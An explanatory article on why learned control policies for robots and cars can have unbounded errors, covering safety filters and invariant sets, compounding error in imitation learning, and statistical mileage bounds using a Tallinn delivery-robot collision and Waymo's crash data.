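# Learned policies in physical systems: why unbounded errors matter and where formal guarantees sit

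## Learned policies, bounds and the layers of a physical system

A learned policy is a trained model that maps sensor readings, or estimates of the state of the world, to actions or planned paths. Such policies steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms. Engineers usually train a neural network on recordings of people doing the task (imitation learning), or let it act, mostly in simulation, and reward good outcomes (reinforcement learning). The network's behavior depends on a very large number of numerical parameters set during training, not on a rule that someone wrote down, so a policy can do well in almost every trial while its developer cannot state a limit on how often, or how badly, it will fail.

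Control engineers, by contrast, have traditionally relied on mathematical models. To design an autopilot, they model the aircraft, write a rule for the controller, and try to prove that the rule will keep the modeled aircraft within safe limits. Much current work tries to combine this approach with machine learning by putting components with proven properties in or around the learned ones.

Pavement delivery robots, which must not hit people, illustrate most of what is at stake. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that almost every delivery robot company has moved from remote human drivers to autonomous machines, with people stepping in only when necessary. One of the largest operators is Starship Technologies, founded in 2014. Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that the company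 has 2,700 robots, which make 100,000 road crossings a day, and trains its AI models on data from some 200 million crossings. On the evening of 26 October 2026, one of these robots drove onto a junction in Tallinn, reportedly against a red light, and a city bus braked hard to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company counted up to nine injured, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026).

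### From sensors to motors

In engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. Here it is the robot's body, wheels and load, and the way they respond to the ground. The stack is the chain of components from sensing through planning and control to the motors and brakes.

| Layer | In the delivery robot | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, wheel-speed sensors, light sensor | Images and measurements |
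| Perception and state estimation | Finds people, kerbs and signals; estimates the robot's own position and speed | "Person three metres ahead, walking left" |
| Planning | Picks a path for the next few seconds | A path with a speed at each point |
| Control | Compares the path with the actual motion, many times a second | Motor and brake commands |
| Actuation | Motors and brakes | Force on the ground |

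The chain is a loop because each movement changes what the cameras see next, and so changes the next command. Trained models can fill one of these layers or several. A learned policy may do only the planning, leaving conventional software to track the path, or it may cover everything from images to motor commands. A vision-language-action model does the latter. It is a large model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. Both arrangements are in use. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes functions that share a single model as well as functions split between learned and engineered parts.

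The choice matters for anyone who wants a guarantee. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and times. A camera delivers pixels, and a single network that turns them into wheel torque may contain no number that anyone can identify as the distance to the nearest person. Some other component then has to estimate that distance before it can be used in a proof. Zheng and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on one model's test score, since information gets lost or altered at every boundary between layers. For example, a pedestrian detector with an excellent benchmark result is of little use if its output reaches the brakes too late.

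### Three meanings of "unbounded error"

People who complain that a learned policy has unbounded errors may mean any of three things, and a component that fixes one may not fix the others.

Drift is a deviation from the intended path that grows with time. Suppose a robot's heading is off by one degree and nothing corrects it. The robot will be 17 centimetres to one side after 10 metres and 1.75 metres after 100 metres, which on many pavements puts it in the road. Ordinary feedback removes such errors. A learned policy can amplify them, because a small deviation leads to views that the training data did not contain, and the policy's output for those views may be even worse. In some imitation-trained controllers, the error grows exponentially.

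The phrase can also mean a failure probability with no known upper limit. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day it makes 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. That robot's failure rate is known, but a harder case is a policy that has failed too rarely for anyone to estimate its rate well. For a fleet with 100,000 crossings a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one bad crossing every ten days, while a rate of one in ten thousand means ten every day, but telling very low rates apart by driving alone takes enormous mileage.

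Training lowers the average error over many examples, but a low average doesn't rule out a very large error on a particular image. For example, a policy that slows correctly for 9,999 pedestrians and accelerates towards the next one still has a very good average.

### Why clipping the outputs does not bound the harm

The obvious remedy for an extreme output is to limit it to a fixed range. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on protecting complex controllers, describes the standard ways to do this. If the motors accept commands between −1 and 1, the simplest clamp replaces a command *u* with max(−1, min(1, *u*)), and a smooth version uses a curve such as tanh(*u*). Both produce a command that the motors can carry out, though the motors would have imposed a similar limit anyway.

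Harm, however, depends on the state in which a command takes effect. The same full-speed command that is harmless on an empty pavement can injure a child half a metre ahead. Including full braking in the permitted range does not guarantee safety either. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared has a stopping distance of *v*²/2*a*, or 1 metre. If a person stands 0.8 metres ahead, every command in the range ends in contact, and even with the brakes fully on the robot hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues give the more extreme example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

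In Tallinn, the robot caused injuries by driving onto a crossing at ordinary speed, which is well within any motor limit. The robot is small, with a payload of up to 15 kilograms, and the injured were inside the bus. A motor limit caps the energy the robot brings to a collision, but it doesn't limit what a bus driver has to do to avoid one.

### Safety specifications and invariant sets

A safety specification is a precise statement of which states or behaviours must never occur. "Must not hit people" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the robot has failed if a runner collides with it while it is parked. Hobbs and colleagues write specifications as inequalities on the state of the system. For example, if two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the distance between them minus 30 must never fall below zero. For the robot, let *d* be the gap between it and a small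 margin drawn around a person standing ahead of it. The specification is that *d* must never fall below zero.

Meeting the specification at this moment is not enough, as the car two feet from the wall shows. What an engineer wants is an invariant set: a set of states in which some available control can always keep the system, once it is inside. With speed *v* towards the person and maximum braking *a*, such a set consists of the states where *d* is at least zero and

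*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

In the proof, the robot brakes fully. The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, so the right-hand side falls at the rate 2*av*, and the left-hand side falls at the same rate. The difference between them therefore stays constant until the robot stops, after which it can remain at rest. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same example with a maximum acceleration of 1 and call the largest set of this kind the viability kernel. If the robot is outside this set but has not yet made contact, a collision is inevitable.

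The practical gain is large because a component that protects the person only has to compare the current values of two numbers and act before the inequality fails. It does not have to foresee everything the policy might do. But few real systems reduce to two numbers. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for computing invariant sets scale poorly to complex machines with many state variables, and may return a set far smaller than the largest possible one. A robot confined to such a small set would stop for people it could easily have passed.

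### Proofs, samples and grades

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification whenever the stated assumptions hold. The braking argument is a small example, and it covers every speed and distance in the set, including combinations nobody has tested.

A statistical bound is an upper limit on a failure rate, inferred from samples at a stated confidence. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said after the collision that its robots had already passed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times. If those were 4,000 independent trials under similar conditions, with no failures, they would support an upper limit of about one in 1,335 at 95% confidence, and no lower limit. This is because robots with a failure probability of one in 1,335 would still complete 4,000 crossings without a failure one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 crossings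 a day would produce about 75 failures. The bound is also valid only if future crossings resemble past ones, and many daytime crossings are weak evidence about crossings on a dark evening.

Safety standards turn the reliability that society demands into grades called integrity levels. A level sets how reliable a developer must show a safety function to be, but it does not supply the proof. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, uses the letters A to D and assigns them according to how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. The grade applies to a function, such as "brake before reaching a person", and a higher grade requires stricter development and testing as well as rarer hardware faults. The required reliability can be very high. In commercial aviation, Hobbs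 and colleagues write, developers must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

### The conditional form of every guarantee

Formal guarantees for physical systems all establish that the system will not reach an unsafe state if the model of the plant, the sensing and the specification are right. The proof is seldom the weak part, but any of these three conditions can be false at a given time.

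The model of the plant includes the braking figure *a*. On wet leaves the robot might manage 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, which doubles its stopping distance to 2 metres. The theorem is then true only of the modelled robot. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees are invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. Their remedy is to model a range of behaviour and prove safety for the whole range, which makes the robot more cautious on dry days. The model must also include timing. The robot keeps moving while the computer works, so a delay of a quarter of a second between image and brake adds half a metre at the robot's speed. A component that checks a predicted path only at sampled instants has not strictly ruled out a violation between them.

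The Tallinn collision seems to have been a failure of sensing. According to Starship, the robot's manufacturer, darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's point of view, and the robot's light sensor did not work properly (El Cronista, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*). If Starship is right, a proof that the robot never enters a crossing on red would not have prevented the collision, as long as the proven component got the colour of the light from the same sensing system.

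The specification can be wrong even when everything else works. The robot in the Tallinn collision would have satisfied "must not hit people" throughout, even as the bus passengers fell. Estonia's rules require more. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Maria Pashkevich of the Transport Administration explains that a robot must make sure it is safe to cross, give way, and not endanger other road users. This requirement is better but much harder to write as an inequality.

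Zheng and colleagues propose writing such conditions as contracts between components. A contract for the pedestrian detector would specify the sensor quality, delay and operating domain under which its output is valid, and would require the detector to report "unknown" when these conditions aren't met. The operating domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is approved to work. Contracts like this help only with failures that some component can detect.

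### Why a robot cannot simply try again

Much ordinary software copes with faults by retrying a failed request or restoring a database to its last good state, and the user loses a few seconds. But a moving machine has momentum, so even after a correct decision to stop, it travels a metre or more along the pavement.

Some of its errors are also permanent. Engadget mentions a man in New Jersey who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury after a delivery robot hit his bicycle. A second attempt may repeat the harm. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that a robot struck the same woman repeatedly.

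Pausing is not always safe either. A delivery robot can stop, but halfway across a road it becomes an obstacle, and after the Tallinn collision Starship's remote team was responsible for moving the robot to the kerb. That team does not watch every robot. Aaviksoo told ERR News that, with several thousand of them in the world, constant monitoring is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues use a circle in which it can loiter as its safe state. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. Each is an invariant set, and the machine must still be able to reach it when something goes wrong.

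### Where a guarantee can sit

Engineers have several places to choose from, and some systems use more than one:

- Inside the policy. The engineer proves a property of the trained network itself, for example that no input within a defined range makes it output "accelerate" when a person is close ahead.
- After the policy, between it and the motors. A safety filter receives each proposed action and changes it only as far as safety requires. In the robot it would let the policy steer freely and trim the speed whenever *v*² approached 2*ad*.
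- Beside the policy. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to trust, stands ready with its own commands, such as "brake in a straight line", and a monitor hands it the motors when a violation is near. Runtime assurance is the general name for checking an untrusted controller during operation and overriding it in this way; Hobbs and colleagues count safety filters under it too.
- Above the policy. A component judges whole plans or the permission to operate at all. It may check each planned path before the robot follows it, or refuse a route with a junction outside the approved operating domain.

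A safety filter can also act on a policy's observations. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares this approach with filtering the actions of a collision-avoiding policy for small drones. When satellite positioning degrades, the observation filter gives the policy a worst-case estimate of the situation and does not alter its actions.

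## An imitation-learned controller whose error grows exponentially

Researchers have a precise theory of drift for policies learned by imitation. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, an expert (a human operator or an existing controller) performs the task while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts a network until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible, much as it would fit a network to labelled photographs.

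Imitation learning works well only if future inputs resemble the recorded ones. Unlike an image classifier, a controller influences its next input. If an expert always drove a delivery robot down the middle of the pavement, the recordings don't include the view from one side, so training doesn't constrain what the learned controller does once the robot strays there. Researchers call the resulting growth of small deviations compounding error. Gao and colleagues conclude that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot reaches.

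### The classical result

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, in the situations the expert encounters, and each step's loss is between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the clone's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. The clone can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, after which it may face unfamiliar situations and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because the loss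 does grow this fast in some problems.

Foster, Block and Misra later revisited the quadratic dependence in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that, with a suitable training loss, imitation need not get worse as the task gets longer.

Both results, however, need a clone that reproduces the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is feasible when the actions are buttons in a video game or words in a sentence, but not when they are real numbers, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate the difference in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with a learner that has *n* exact samples of an unknown function. Its estimate can be within about 1/*n* of the function and still be expected to match it exactly at none of the new points. In the classical bound, ε would then be 1, and the bound would exceed the highest cost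 the task allows.

### A clone with no training error that diverges

A small example shows what can happen instead. Let a robot drive forward along a pavement, and let *y* be its sideways offset from the intended line. The offset changes according to

*y*(*t*+1) = 0.5*y*(*t*) + *u*,

where *u* is the steering command. The plant is forgiving: with *u* = 0, any offset halves at every step. The expert starts on the line and stays there, so every recording has *y* = 0 and *u* = 0.

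Suppose training returns the clone *u* = 0.6*y*. On the expert's data it outputs 0.6 × 0 = 0, which is correct, so its training error is zero. In operation the offset becomes 0.5*y* + 0.6*y* = 1.1*y* at every step. If the offset is measured in metres, a one-millimetre disturbance puts the robot about 12 centimetres off its line after 50 steps, more than 1 metre off after 73 and about 13.8 metres off after 100. A 50-step test would have shown little sign of the problem.

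More recordings of the same kind would not help. Any clone of the form *u* = *ky* has zero training error, but the offset decays to zero only if *k* is between −1.5 and 0.5, and the data contain no information about *k*. Limiting the command to between −1 and 1 stops the growth in this example at *y* = 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. That is still 2,000 times the original disturbance, and limiting the command bounds the offset only because this plant settles without control.

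### The 2025 lower bound

In this example, a sensible learner with no data about *y* would output zero there and leave the plant to recover. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no such default works in general, even under assumptions that seem to favour the learner.

In this setting, states and actions are vectors of real numbers, and both the plant and the expert are deterministic and smooth. The learner receives *n* recordings, each *H* steps long. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot practise on the plant or consult the expert again. The plant is also strongly stable, both by itself and under the expert's control. If it runs twice from different starting states, the gap between the runs after *t* steps is at most *C*ρ^*t* times the initial gap, for some constant *C* and ρ below 1, and the effect of any difference in commands fades at the same rate. The pavement example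 meets this condition with *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

The theorem concerns "simple policies", which choose each action from the current state alone. A simple policy's average output varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network trained on squared error is a simple policy if it is smooth, with or without added Gaussian noise of fixed size.

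Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of plants and experts in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's data down to about ε_*n*, a quantity that falls as a power of *n*. Yet for every method that returns simple policies, some member of the family makes the expected extra cost in operation at least a constant times the smaller of

1.05^*H* × ε_*n* and 1/(*ML*²).

Here *L* limits how steeply the policy's output can change with the state, and *M* limits how quickly that slope can change. The first term multiplies the training error by about 130 over 100 steps and by about 17,000 over 200. If ε_*n* falls as 1/*n*, keeping that term constant requires doubling the number of demonstrations for every 14 extra steps. The second term caps how large the guaranteed error can grow.

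A companion theorem shows that the large error occurs with at least a fixed probability, so it does not come only from very rare crashes. The bound holds for any training method, provided that the resulting policy is simple. It therefore covers behaviour cloning and also offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data with known rewards.

### Two plants with identical recordings

The proof rests on a pair of plants that a learner cannot tell apart. One member of the published family, with its free parameter set to one half, has two coordinates, *y* and *z*, and two commands, *u* and *w*:

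- Plant A: *y* becomes 1.5*y* + 0.75*z* + *u*, and *z* becomes −0.75*y* + *w*.
- Plant B: *y* becomes −0.875*y* + 0.75*z* + *u*, and *z* becomes *w*.

In this part of the construction, *y* is always 0 in the expert's recordings. When *y* = 0, the expert applies *u* = −0.75*z* and *w* = 0 in both plants, which keeps *y* at zero, so the recordings from the two plants are identical.

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, a growing *y* makes *z* negative, and *z* pulls *y* back. The expert's command −0.75*z* exactly cancels that pull, so a clone that copies it removes what kept the plant stable. Whether *y* grows then depends on the clone's own response to *y*. If the clone's command is *u* = *ay* − 0.75*z*, each step multiplies *y* by 1.5 + *a* in plant A and by −0.875 + *a* in plant B. These factors always differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Even with the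 best compromise, *a* = −0.3125, the error grows by a factor of about 1.19 per step in either plant. The objector's default of doing nothing would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert's response to *z*.

The construction still needs a way to push the clone off *y* = 0, so it includes a second region where the expert must compute a complicated function of the state to land exactly on zero. The clone's estimate of that function is off by about ε_*n*, which displaces it along *y*. Smoothness then prevents the clone from copying the expert on the recorded line while behaving quite differently right beside it.

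### Which policies each result covers

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove results for richer policies, for unstable plants and for better data.

| Result | Plant and data | Policies covered | Error in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lower bound | Plant stable with and without the expert | Simple policies: current state only, smooth average output, same noise in every state | At least of order 1.05^*H* times the training error, up to a ceiling |
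| Lower bound for richer random policies | Same plants, enough demonstrations | Current state only, smooth average output; noise may vary with the state, under a mild condition on its spread | Same growth, up to a ceiling that falls as data increase, but more slowly than the training error |
| Lower bound for unstable plants | Expert stabilises a plant that may be unstable without control | All policies, including random, non-smooth and history-dependent ones | At least of order 2^*H* times the training error, up to a ceiling |
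| Upper bound for well-spread data | Expert stabilises the plant; its states spread smoothly over a region | Deterministic, smooth, bounded policies with small training error | At most proportional to *H* times the training error, plus a term for the edges of the data |

The result for richer random policies is weaker than it appears in the table, because it uses a measure that gives extra weight to large errors and the divergence it establishes is rare. The result for unstable plants has neither limitation. In the worst case, recordings of expert control alone are not enough, whatever the network and training method. However, the unstable-plant result requires a plant with many state variables, about 43 for a task of 100 steps.

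### Asking the expert to correct the clone

The oldest remedy, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger, changes the training data. It trains a first clone, lets it act, and has the expert label each state the clone reached with the action they would have taken. It adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on everything, and repeats. After enough rounds, one of the policies has an expected extra cost of about *uT*ε, where ε is the error in the states that the policies themselves visit and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

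The guarantee is therefore useful mainly where mistakes are recoverable. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with *T*. If a robot has already fallen off the kerb, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes that the training loss is at least 1 whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's, and such a loss is hard to keep small when the actions are steering angles.

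DAgger has worked well in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which compares imitation with reinforcement learning when the policy has only partial information, reports that DAgger performed best on all its tasks. *InfraVLA* (2026) uses a variant to train a navigation policy that also uses fixed cameras in the surroundings. When the policy leaves the demonstrated path, a supervisor takes over and drives the robot back, and this return is added to the training data. The supervisor is a path-planning program in simulation and would be a person on a real robot.

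That person's time is expensive. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people instead staged failures and filmed themselves recovering with their own hands, which yielded more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating a robot remotely. Corrections can also teach a policy to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) found that policies trained on corrections made after an error often did this. Policies trained on corrections made before the error did it less in every setting tested, though each comparison used only ten successful episodes per method.

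DAgger also poses a safety problem, because it requires letting a partly trained policy control the machine. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *DART* that DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less reward than the supervisor.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Laskey and colleagues' own method leaves the expert in charge but adds random disturbances to the expert's commands. The disturbances are tuned to resemble the clone's likely errors, so the recordings show how the expert recovers from them. On the humanoid, the expert's reward fell by only 5% during training. When people taught a physical Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, the method performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning.

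In the pavement example, suppose a disturbance pushes *y* to 0.05 and the expert keeps *u* = 0 while the offset halves. The clone *u* = 0.6*y* would output 0.03 there. Its training error is no longer zero, so training will push the coefficient 0.6 towards zero.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a guarantee for a simple version. The robot executes the expert's command plus noise, but the recorder stores the command without the noise, and half of the demonstrations have no noise. The error in operation is then at most a constant times *T* times the training error on the mixture. This holds even for plants that are unstable without control, where the 2025 lower bound rules out every method that uses only undisturbed recordings. For the guarantee to hold, the expert must stabilise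 the plant, the plant, expert and clone must all be smooth, and the noise must not be too large for that smoothness. The expert doesn't have to watch the clone or return for further rounds.

In simulated locomotion tasks, training on a single batch of such data worked as well as DAgger and the method from Laskey and colleagues. Storing the noisy commands instead of the clean ones gave very poor results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. It would probably also be unacceptable in the steering of a car in traffic.

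### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking changes the policy but not the data. The network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network uses a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that virtually all leading robot policies now use action chunking.

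Looking less often makes the controller in the pavement example safer, because the plant is stable on its own and the feedback makes the offset grow. Suppose the clone plans four actions at a time, using an internal model in which its first command removes the offset completely. It outputs 0.6*y* and then three zeros. The model is wrong, so the first command multiplies the real offset by 1.1. The offset then halves three times while the robot follows the zeros, ending at about 14% of its starting value, so the controller converges even though its response to *y* is still faulty.

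Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that executing actions in sufficiently long chunks keeps the error in operation within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task. This holds if the plant is stable without control and the policy would stabilise the model it plans with. The model need not be accurate, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. Predicting many actions but executing only the first does not give this guarantee.

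Whether chunking helps depends on the condition on the plant. Many robot arms meet it because the policy only sends target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. In simulated running, where no such controller steadied the body, chunking made performance much worse. Chunking also delays reactions. A delivery robot that commits to one second of actions at 2 metres per second can travel 2 metres before it responds to a child stepping into its path.

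Researchers disagree about how much of chunking's success comes from reducing compounding error. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. They also proved that in smooth, deterministic plants the worst-case error grows as 2^*H* for single-step policies, while chunks and delays of *k* steps share the smaller bound (*k*+1)^(*H*/*k*). They attribute this to older observations containing less accumulated error. For *H* = 100 and *k* = 10, the bound falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to be useful for safety.

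Delay did not explain all of chunking's advantage. On a harder task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, delayed policies succeeded 51.6% of the time and chunked ones 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, since a chunked policy in effect combines many predictors that each rely on observations of a different age. Human demonstrators also pause before changing direction, and a policy that reacts only to the current image cannot reproduce a pause of a set length. A higher success rate with chunking therefore does not by itself measure how much error had been compounding.

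### More expressive policies

The lower bound for stable plants also does not cover policies that are not simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional plant that multiplies its state by either +ρ or −ρ at every step, with ρ above 1. The learner knows ρ but not the sign. No smooth deterministic rule is safe for both signs, but a policy that alternates between the commands −ρ*x* and +ρ*x* brings the state to zero within two steps whichever sign is correct. Choosing between the two commands by coin toss also eventually brings the state to zero, though an unlucky run of tosses first drives it far away.

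The practical counterpart is the diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by refining random noise in stages and whose randomness can vary with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues tested learned policies on a plant built from their proof. Ordinary behaviour cloning diverged, diffusion policies did better, and diffusion policies that output actions in chunks did better still. Random commands outperformed every learned policy because the stable plant damped their effect.

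The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and no general theorem supports it. Lazzati and colleagues found that their trained diffusion policies rarely offered clearly different actions in the same state, so choosing randomly between actions may not be why such policies work. Rounding actions to a finite list, as language-style models do, does not avoid the problem either. Simchowitz and colleagues' bounds imply that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that no method can in general do better than an error proportional to the length of the task.

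### From the theorem to robots in use

The 2025 theorem establishes that each learning method fails on some plant in a specially built family. The same method may do well on the other plants in the family and on every real machine, so the theorem does not imply that cloned robots must diverge. A real clone also need not learn a dangerous response to *y*, since a value of *k* below 0.5 fits the pavement data as well as 0.6 does.

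Ordinary robot hardware also helps. Lazzati and colleagues calculate that worst-case error grows quadratically, not exponentially, when the commands are absolute positions that a low-level controller reaches almost at once. Human experts may help too, because they wobble and correct themselves, so their recordings are closer to the well-spread data of the positive result. Experiments suggest that compounding error is a moderate problem that depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it strongly affected the best number of actions to execute at a time only in the smallest dataset (100 demonstrations), and had modest effects above 200. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of recovery after deviations, found that one policy can often recover from states that are difficult for another, so leaving the demonstrated path does not necessarily cause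 failure.

The theorem implies that a very low error on held-out expert recordings, a common kind of evidence, does not show that a robot will stay near its path. In Simchowitz and colleagues' experiment, that error fell throughout training while the controller's performance in operation worsened.

A proof that the learned policy and the plant are stable together would close the gap. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost in operation is then at most *C*(2 + *L*)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, regardless of task length. For the pavement robot with the clone *u* = 0, that factor is 4. For a camera-driven arm, an engineer would first need trustworthy values of *C* and ρ, and therefore a model of the arm and everything it touches. A filter after the policy can stop a diverging arm without this stability proof, but it also needs a model of what the arm will do next.

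## Bounding the failure rate of self-driving cars by miles driven

Nobody has a trustworthy model of everything a car can meet in city traffic, so developers of self-driving cars cannot prove that a learned policy will stay safe there. They can instead bound its failure rate statistically by letting the cars drive and counting the failures. This works even when the policy is a network nobody can analyse, but the number of miles required grows as the acceptable failure rate falls.

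Most of the evidence comes from two companies. Waymo runs driverless taxis and publishes their mileage. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes private cars while a human driver supervises.

### The limit after a clean record

Suppose a car has a probability λ of failing in any given mile, the same for every mile and independent of what happened before. The probability that it completes *n* miles without a failure is (1 − λ)^*n*, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

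e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The probability that the true rate lies below 3/*n* also depends on what was known beforehand, so a confidence of 95% does not mean that this probability is 95%. The limit of one in 1,335 for the Tallinn junction came from the same calculation with *n* = 4,000.

One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and three failures raise it to about 7.8/*n*. A developer whose test fleet has one fatal crash therefore needs over 50% more miles to support the same claim.

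Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars would have to cover that distance without a death, which would take twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate takes far longer than bounding it. The relative uncertainty of a count of *k* events is about 1.96/√*k*, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

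Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about flight software in 1993. To support the claim that a computer fails at most once per billion hours, testers must run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one machine, or 340 years with a thousand. They concluded that testing cannot establish such reliability. Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can test for long enough to learn how rarely the programs fail together.

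The target for cars is much easier to reach than the one for aviation. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, so the aviation target is about 270 times stricter. A large taxi fleet can realistically drive 275 million miles.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash data on a website called the Waymo safety hub, which compares the taxis' crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. The counts in the last column below are calculated from the percentages and differences on the hub and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

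| Event | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no worse | Waymo's crashes in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (RAND's figure, all US roads) | 0.0109 | 275 million | Not listed separately |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 3 (95% below the benchmark) |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | About 80 (82% below) |
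| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | About 183 (82% below) |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. For the three serious crashes, it gives an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8. Even at 8.8, the rate would be about 85% below the benchmark, provided the benchmark is right. For the 183 injury crashes, the interval is roughly 157 to 212, which is 79% to 85% below the benchmark.

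The result for deaths is much weaker. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human figure of 1.09. If all three killed someone, the limit would be about 2.9. So the mileage alone does not yet show that Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers do. The large gap in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but only by inference from one kind of harm to another.

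Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, at 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 96% and 93%. The early results were probably not due to luck, since the reductions held as the mileage grew almost fivefold.

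The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also provides independent support in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial contacts, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over that distance. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

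### Disputes over the human benchmark

Each of these percentages depends on an estimated human crash rate. Many people never report their crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to a still large 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which, if anything, understates Waymo's advantage.

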